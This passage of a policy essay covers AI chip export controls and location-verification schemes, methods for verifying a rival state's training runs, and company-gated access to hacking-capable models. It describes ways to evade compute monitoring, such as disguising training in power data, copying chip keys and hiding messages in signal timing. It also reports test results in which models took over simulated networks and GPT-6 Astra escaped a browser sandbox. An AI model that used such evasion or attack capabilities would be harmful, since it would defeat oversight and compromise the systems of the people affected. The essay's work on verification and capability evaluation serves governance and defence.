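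Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose among these methods. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that companies could pick whichever they prefer, whereas Laiba Rehman reads the text as leaving the decision to the Commerce Department. If exporters chose, they would have a reason to pick the cheapest method, which may also be the easiest to cheat. A sensible compromise is CSET's recommendation that Commerce set reliability standards and accept any method that meets them.

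Commerce would have to impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law, so by about December 2027 if Donald Trump signs the defence package promptly. The May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. The department could require only what is practicable, using techniques feasible on the day of enactment. A company could therefore argue that a technique nobody had yet used at scale was not feasible on that day.

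As introduced, the bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. This requirement needs no new technology and could be valuable by itself, since a distributor often notices an odd order long before a government does.

The clause on kill switches is narrower than its defenders claim. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group that supports the bill, says in its leaflet *The Chip Security Act* that the text "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The passage it quotes says that nobody may read the law as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Commerce Department could not use this law to order Nvidia to build a remote off switch, but the quoted words would not stop Nvidia from building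 one anyway, or Congress from requiring one in another law.

The bill also does little about the chips already in China. It applies when a chip changes owners or crosses a border, and the current owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to report either event.

### The route into the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House followed on 15 May. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes one supporter as saying that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way of knowing where chips went after the first export. The House committee approved its amended version 42–0. The Senate then put companion versions of this bill and two related ones into its defence authorisation bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use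 Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking tools.

The House and Senate next had to reconcile their versions of the defence bill. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, had died at that stage the year before. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort in 2025, with White House backing, to remove it.

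On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved including all three bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this his first signal of support. Eastland's sources said that his was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that the bills had changed little. When she wrote, the final package had not appeared, though her sources expected it within days, and neither chamber had passed it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law unless someone removes it at the last moment.

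### Timing a chip's reply

Most supporters have in mind ping-based location verification, which relies on the speed of light as an upper limit on how fast a signal can travel. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip and wasn't prepared in advance. It also records how long the reply took.

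The delay limits how far away the chip can be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection.

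A fast reply in this test is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy or that someone deliberately delayed the reply, which is easy to do. Internet traffic also takes detours, so even a chip nobody has tampered with will usually look farther away than it is. IAPS describes a data packet that went from Moscow to New York through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km.

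A smuggler with a private link might send signals by radio or satellite, which travel at up to 300,000 km a second. At that speed, the 4-millisecond reply would still put the chip within 600 km, but slower replies may be inconclusive. Suppose a chip in Bangkok replies to the Singapore server in 20 milliseconds. If the signal went by fibre, the chip is within 2,000 km of the server, which rules out Shenzhen. If it went at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 3,000 km, so the chip could be in Shenzhen. After some experiments with real reply times, IAPS thinks that assuming the higher speed could quite often make it impossible to confirm the location of chips that haven't been smuggled, perhaps more than half the time.

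The remedy is more landmark servers. Each server's reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. With excellent coverage, recent methods have achieved a median error of less than 10 km, although most of that research assumed nobody was trying to cheat. Coverage matters most near borders. A 4-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out the Chinese city of Nanning, a little over 300 km away, and C4ADS identified Vietnam as one of the routes.

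GPS is far more precise than this but too easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built a device that fakes GPS signals for about $200, and satellite signals often don't reach inside data centres. Internet addresses are also unreliable. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a licence for export to China, at addresses that appeared to be Chinese. Lava warned that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China while the hardware was somewhere else, and that it had not established any breach of export controls. A smuggler could also use a proxy to make chips in China appear to be elsewhere.

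### Silent chips and copied keys

A chip cannot respond to a ping if it is switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, which is when many diversions probably happen. Exporters could partly make up for this by requiring every chip to respond to a ping within, say, 60 days of delivery.

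Missing replies would then become the main source of suspicion, though many would have harmless causes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a million exported chips should be replying and that smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them. If 90% of the diverted chips and 5% of the others fail to reply in a given month, 18,000 smuggled chips and 49,000 legitimate ones will be silent. Only about 27% of the silent chips would be smuggled, but that is about 13 times the 2% that officials would find by checking chips at random. This is what Feldgoise means when he describes the purpose of location checks as generating leads. A false alarm here would send an inspector on an unnecessary trip, whereas under a regime of threatened sabotage it could lead to an airstrike.

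A more serious weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A computer in an approved country could then answer for a chip that had gone to China, and its response times would match the approved location. They propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it has not been tested at scale against a determined opponent.

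Supporters reply that an imperfect check can still be useful. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would take considerable research to develop. It argues that they would still deter large projects, because a smuggler supplying a big data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is persuasive for commercial smugglers, who need to make a profit and avoid arrest. It is less persuasive for an intelligence service, which could reuse a successful attack on one chip design against every chip of that kind. IAPS similarly thinks that a registry of chip owners combined with location checks would probably make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state smugglers.

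### Pings or inspectors

CSET compared five broad ways of checking where chips are. An inspector can visit them, view them over video, or have the owner mail them in. Companies can also use inventory software or geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only visits and pings met all four standards.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and a practical method of copying keys would presumably weaken it. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections.

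Cost helps explain why. IAPS estimates that a software-based ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is less than Chinese universities paid for the 56 chips that C4ADS found. Adding another chip costs almost nothing, whereas inspectors have to travel to every site every year. If a visit cost $10,000, visiting each of 200 data centres once a year would cost $2 million annually. The IAPS figure probably leaves out the cost of officials to follow up leads, which may turn out to be the larger expense. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources even for its existing work.

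If a block of 5,000 chips stops responding, someone still has to visit the site to see whether the racks are empty. Inspections are also the obvious option for data centres that stay offline for security reasons, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests. Laiba Rehman objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can arrange for the right number of machines to be in the room. Nuclear inspectors deal with this through random or short-notice visits. The bill's wording allows Commerce to require the same but doesn't oblige it to.

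### Feasibility, backdoors and lost customers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, called the bill's mechanisms new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, has said that Nvidia told him privately it could locate its chips, according to *NVIDIA*, a report by Βλαχάκης (2026) on the Greek site Techblog.

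Nvidia's own products and customer requirements now make it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* relayed a Reuters report that the company had developed optional software to estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its replies. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence program, which can show US government auditors where the chips are. The software is still untested against smugglers, who, unlike cooperative customers, would try to defeat it.

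At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied having any backdoors. Software experts told Reuters that location checks were possible without weakening a chip's security (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*).

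They are probably right about the engineering, because a chip that signs a random number and returns it does not have to accept any other command. But the Chip Security Act would make Beijing's accusation about location tracking true, and a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that the chips have no remote shutdown. Nvidia could help by letting outsiders inspect the code that answers the pings, which it could do without revealing any keys.

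Customers closer to home worry about privacy. The checks need only the chip's identity and the time its reply took, so they do not expose a customer's data or models. IAPS describes them as a way for owners to support their claims about where their chips are, rather than a way for governments to spy on them. But a complete list of chip locations would be valuable to a thief or, after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf, to a military planner. Such information can leak, as Lava's discovery shows. It came from a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool that operators had left open to the internet, and the same flaw exposed more than 12,000 processors belonging to nearly 300 organisations. As a precaution, the landmark servers could record only whether each chip passed, and keep exact delays only for those that failed.

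The commercial fear is that buyers who dislike being tracked will turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. CSIS asks whether foreign customers would keep trusting American technology that contains such controls. The Action Fund answers that location checks would allow more exports, because the alternative is to refuse licences to whole countries where chips might be diverted. This is a good argument in the case of Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, provided that Washington relaxes its licensing in return. The bill's backers promise that it will, but none of the provisions quoted above requires the Commerce Department to do so.

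This fear applies less to China itself. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip did not appear to alter China's drive to build its own AI hardware. If Chinese companies will move to Huawei as soon as they can, with or without tracking, then Nvidia would lose few sales there because of tracking.

### Renting chips from abroad

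A chip can be where its export licence says and still be used by a company that could never have bought it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would return the same result in both cases. Smuggling is a real problem and location is the right thing to measure for it, so the article goes too far in concluding that location data has little value for national security. But its example does identify a second problem that the Chip Security Act does not address.

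Tang and Tran describe remote access through cloud companies as the easiest way around the chip controls. It is also cheap. By the earlier formula, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A customer could do that much computing in about 48 days by renting 2,000 of the chips used in the earlier examples, with only data crossing a border. At $2 an hour per chip, this would cost about $4.6 million.

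Better location checks could increase demand for rented chips, because a Chinese laboratory that finds it harder to smuggle chips has more reason to rent them. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Its rule, which Eastland describes as a first step, is meant to keep Chinese companies from using chip clusters that could train advanced AI models. The National Security Council and the Treasury directed Commerce to act. The AI Overwatch Act contains further provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

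A rule on renting chips has to work through the data centre's operator, because only the operator knows who is paying. But the named customer may be a shell company. C4ADS needed corporate records from several places to conclude only that Megaspeed's owners might have Chinese ties, while a cloud company has days to decide on a new customer and a commercial interest in saying yes. Banks face the same problem with money laundering, and governments have dealt with it, imperfectly, by making banks identify the real owner of an account and report suspicious accounts.

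A restriction that applied only to clusters of tens of thousands of chips would stop a Chinese company from renting enough compute for the largest frontier runs, but would miss the 2,000 chips in the DeepSeek example. A much lower limit would cover those chips, but it would also require many universities and start-ups that have done nothing wrong to prove who they are. It would also give foreign data centres a reason to buy from chipmakers that do not ask about their tenants. Tang and Tran discuss similar trade-offs. These are harder to avoid than the trade-offs of location checks, because an operator has to learn something about its customers to tell one tenant from another.

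## Checking a rival state's training runs

The US government can order an American cloud company to identify its tenants, but it has no such power over a data centre in China. To learn what is being trained there, it needs either spies or China's consent. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers what consent would involve. In his test case, the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a set amount of compute before it starts, and to let it be monitored.

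The agreement would give each government warning, which critics of MAIM say rivals now lack, but it would not limit the size of training runs. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent dominance, because a leader who expected that would lose by giving warning. MAIM is based on the fear of such dominance, so a government that accepts the case for sabotage would welcome the agreement if it was behind and resist it if it was ahead.

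Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if it found a mismatch. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were serious and how to respond to them.

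### What inspectors have to establish

Inspectors would have to show that declared sites are doing what their owners say and that no large undeclared site exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides each task in two. For a declared run, inspectors check that the description is true and that the run obeys the rules. To rule out undeclared runs, they have to look for unrecorded work on known chips and for undeclared chips.

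A state that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. Suppose inspectors would catch a falsified log 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time. Their chance of catching such a state is then 40%, and better log checks would not raise it.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check a rival's training runs: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could soon start using the last three, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The first three need much more research, and until that is done a capable state could probably get around them.

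### Satellites and the 290-day run

Analysts recognise a data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power drawn by 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. Satellite images reveal little about what a site is computing, so they expose few secrets.

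Consider a hidden site right at that limit. By the conversion used earlier for the reporting laws, 10,000 chips perform about 3.46 × 10²³ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²³) ≈ 290 days

That gives a rival more than nine months to notice unusual electricity use or recruit an engineer. If its agencies had a 20% chance of finding the site each month (an invented figure), they would have about an 88% chance of finding it before the run ended. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same site would take only 29 days, and their chance would drop to about 20%. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers might also learn to spread a dangerous training run across many clusters, each too small to monitor.

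The choice of threshold therefore largely determines whether anyone can enforce the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which is far stricter than Daley's test case. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have made it illegal.

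The hidden site in the example could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days, too fast for a satellite search to help. MIRI's draft instead forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations.

Even that limit would give less protection over time, because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to about one after two and a half years to give the same protection. This is the main reason they would also restrict research into AI algorithms. Unlike reporting laws and chip tracking, that restriction would make science less open. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and propose reaching it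 in stages, beginning with transparency measures. Daley's agreement could serve as one of those stages.

### Counting the world's chips

Inspectors can also look for hidden sites by tracking chips through the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten think an inspectorate could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because one company dominates advanced packaging and only three make high-bandwidth memory. Pinging chips to check their location could help keep an inventory of them up to date. Avellar expects that exporters and officials could start checking chips' locations, users and uses within about a year, and that these checks could later support international agreements.

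The chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies presumably know more.

About 1.12 million of the untraced chips are in Chinese hands. The hidden site would need less than 1% of these, so even an inventory that was 99% complete could miss the site. The 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China would be enough for 45 such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training comes to need less compute, finding hidden chips will be the first part of an inspection regime to fail.

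A rival can also learn from an inventory how much compute a country could mobilise and where to aim its missiles. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the same risk. Under MAIM, this exposure would be an advantage.

### Signed logs and FlexHEG

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips have been used for. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. That software can log the chip's activity and sign the log with a key that the owner cannot read. This is called attestation. Confidential Computing could also let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Both sides examine the test program in advance, then the chip runs it on encrypted data and reveals only the result.

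Nvidia and Huawei are among the companies that have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. On-chip features could give inspectors the most detailed evidence of any method, but Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could break the current versions. A chip's signature also gives little assurance to a government that distrusts the manufacturer. Beijing has accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips, and Washington would be very unlikely to accept a log signed by a Huawei chip.

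With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a separate device would do much of the checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea in work commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that works alongside the AI chip in a secure enclosure and measures what the chip is doing. Manufacturers could build this hardware into new chips or retrofit it to existing ones.

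The same device could serve different agreements. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the device could verify that a developer had kept below a limit on model size, reached a required score on safety tests, or reported its test results honestly. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses power readings, but a device that could withstand a hostile government is still a research project. Even a perfect device would give no information about data centres that don't have it installed.

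### Recomputing 300 segments

A training log can be false even if its signature is genuine, so inspectors can test it by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and seals each record with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the record. Inspectors later choose some segments at random, load the saved state, repeat the same steps on the same data and compare the results. They must choose after the developer has sealed the records, or a dishonest developer could falsify only the segments that they weren't going to check.

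*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this method to companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors check *s* of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)*ˢ*

If 1% of segments are false and inspectors check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a long run, this chance depends heavily on the share of segments the developer falsified, but hardly at all on the total number. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give inspectors about a 26% chance, and they need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

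The compute needed for checking depends on how many segments the developer divides the run into. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 segments, checking 300 means repeating 3% of the run, which takes about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3. With a million segments, inspectors would repeat only 0.03%, but the developer would have to save a hundred times as many copies of the model.

Repeating an entire training run would not verify it, even if someone paid for the repeat. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different random starting points end with different weights, so there is no single correct result to compare against. A few steps from a known starting point can be reproduced almost exactly. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces much of the remaining discrepancy to the way specialised chip circuits add up long lists of numbers. Different hardware can produce slightly different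 results, and these errors can accumulate. Engineers can switch off the features responsible or round intermediate results to remove small differences.

Otherwise, inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch. If one honest segment in a thousand fails the comparison by accident, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A looser standard would reduce false alarms but make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would probably need to recheck a failed segment, preferably on different hardware, before accusing anyone.

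*ReplayAudit* reports tests on fine-tuning, which is much smaller than a frontier run. Recomputation also requires the developer to hand over model weights, training data and code, its most valuable secrets. It can check only logged training, so it would miss a second model that the developer trained on the same chips without logging it.

### Power meters and network taps

A power meter could reveal unrecorded training. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Running a finished model for many users produces no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's main supply. It adapts a tracking method from sonar because the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats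 or slows down.

When the operator made no effort to hide the training, the method recognised at least 96% of training runs in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of samples. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, disguised training took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, which would stretch a 100-day run to between 193 and 367 days.

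At that false-alarm rate, daily checks on 200 data centres would produce about 73 false alarms a year, which is manageable if each leads only to a question or a visit. A bigger concern is that the main results come from simulated data centres, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other repetitive work can look like training. They also cite two tests that took measurements much closer to the chips. A fast probe clamped around a chip's power cables identified training with 97% accuracy. Readings from the chips' own sensors gave 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

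Inspectors can't use power readings to determine exactly how much computing took place, because different work uses different amounts of energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) suggests reducing the uncertainty by rerunning declared work on the inspectors' own hardware and measuring the energy it uses. A meter still exposes much less than recomputation does, because it doesn't access the weights or data.

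Network taps are meant to stop a developer from getting the results of secret work out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to compute hashes of everything that passes. If inspectors later became suspicious, they could demand the original data and use the hash to check whether the developer had handed over the right file. A gateway device would also remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in data headers.

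This design is untested, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Taps would not stop someone from carrying a model out on a disk. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so guards would still have to search people at the door.

### Three inspections or seven

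In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, which would also give them a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The two countries failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

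Daley expects a similar problem with AI. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, whereas a biotechnology plant may make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data centre is as visible as a silo but as versatile as the plant, because the same chips may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and the army. Inspectors who study a data centre's chips, connections and network traffic to check a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are.

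Software that finds a forbidden training run in usage reports might also reveal a laboratory's research schedule, and a rival can store the reports until it has better software. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to withhold data, the missing data leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. During the nuclear test-ban talks, for example, opponents correctly emphasised that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity, but preparing the cavity would have been difficult and might have left other evidence.

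The loop is a real danger, but better analysis can also reduce the need for access. Suppose seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test. Three random inspections have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven have a 7% chance. If better instruments leave only ten tremors unexplained, including the test, three inspections have a 30% chance. Inspectors could similarly use power meters to choose which few data centres to visit. This benefit is more likely to outweigh the extra exposure with a meter at the edge of a site than with anything that reads the developer's files.

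### Neutral facilities and limited disclosure

Baker and colleagues propose checking training runs on small computing clusters that both governments can physically secure, so that inspectors don't have to see a developer's secrets. A developer could submit its weights, data and code, and the cluster would redo the computations and release little more than whether the developer had complied. Both governments would have to trust the chips inside, but vetting a thousand chips is much easier than vetting every AI chip in two countries.

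The size of the cluster needed to check a training run depends on how finely the developer divided the run. A neutral facility with 1,000 chips would need about 87 days to repeat 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but less than a day to repeat 0.03%. Developers who want a small facility and quick answers would therefore have to store many more copies of their models during training.

Daley wants inspected states to be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show that a whole regime could keep secrets from a hostile state. Intelligence agencies would still combine the inspection verdicts with satellite images, hiring records and other information. He proposes that the two sides test methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Under this proposal,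 a panel that both sides trust would publish how uncertain the results are but keep the evasion techniques secret. Scientists took two decades to do similar work for the later nuclear test ban treaty.

AI inspectors would have to work much faster. Daley points out that a government gains no warning if it discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. If a secretariat reviewed the records once a quarter, it might not discover the 29-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier until two months after it ended. The secretariat would need to receive data from the logs or meters during training and have the right to demand a quick explanation.

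### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that they included staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. According to the letter, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. This is easier to agree on than a slowdown, because they were asking only for the ability to slow down.

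Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague. Baker and colleagues are more specific. Their list of unsolved problems includes neutral clusters, network taps, power sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and teams paid to defeat them. Power sensors and neutral clusters look like the best places to start, because governments could try them at a few willing data centres without replacing any AI chips or signing a treaty.

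These tools would only partly meet the letter's request, because automated AI development involves much more than large training runs. AI agents could improve algorithms through thousands of experiments, each too small to declare. Daley also mentions gains from longer reasoning, which training thresholds miss too. A meter that distinguishes training from inference would not register either change as a violation, so inspectors would also need to know what the models were being used for. Both governments would be even less willing to share that information.

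## Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and company-run limits on cyber capabilities

Inspectors from a rival state would struggle to learn what people use a model for, but the company that runs the model can read their requests. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI relied on that position to control who could use their strongest models for hacking. Anthropic began with a short list of organisations it had picked, while OpenAI began with an identity check open to thousands of people.

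### The same search serves both sides

Most software contains flaws that its makers don't know about. Someone who finds one can report it to the maker to be patched, or can write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders often need the exploit too, because a working one proves that the flaw is serious and lets them test the patch. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to a security team.

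Attackers move faster than defenders, however. An attacker needs only one open flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, fix them and get every user to install the fixes, which can take hospitals and utilities months. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a tracker in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

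The main argument for gating is that defenders who get a powerful model first can fix many vulnerabilities before attackers have anything similar. The lead is temporary, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* considers gating unusually well suited to hacking, because defenders can use automated vulnerability discovery almost as readily as attackers can. For other dangerous capabilities, there may be no comparable fix.

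### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The best outside evidence on these models comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, which no earlier model had managed. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

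In May, the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which The Decoder identifies as the one Anthropic gave its partners. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The sample is small. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives firmer evidence of progress. The April version had failed to complete this seven-step attack on an industrial control system, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

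OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so by May Anthropic no longer had the only model that could. Some analysts had concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traces part of the confusion to benchmark tests on the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. In February, the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. Both models then beat that trend, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

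These simulations were easier than real attacks on a company with good security, because they had no human defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

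OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for dangerous hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such a system given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach this level. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the sealed area meant to contain malicious web pages, and ran commands on the underlying computer. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full control of a machine running a hardened operating system.

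Outside testers found a large improvement but placed Astra's limit lower than OpenAI did. The security laboratory Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI's and Irregular's results can both be right, since they used different targets and may define "hardened" differently. But OpenAI's rating rests largely on its own tests, and the company has mixed incentives because a Critical rating delays sales but also advertises the product.

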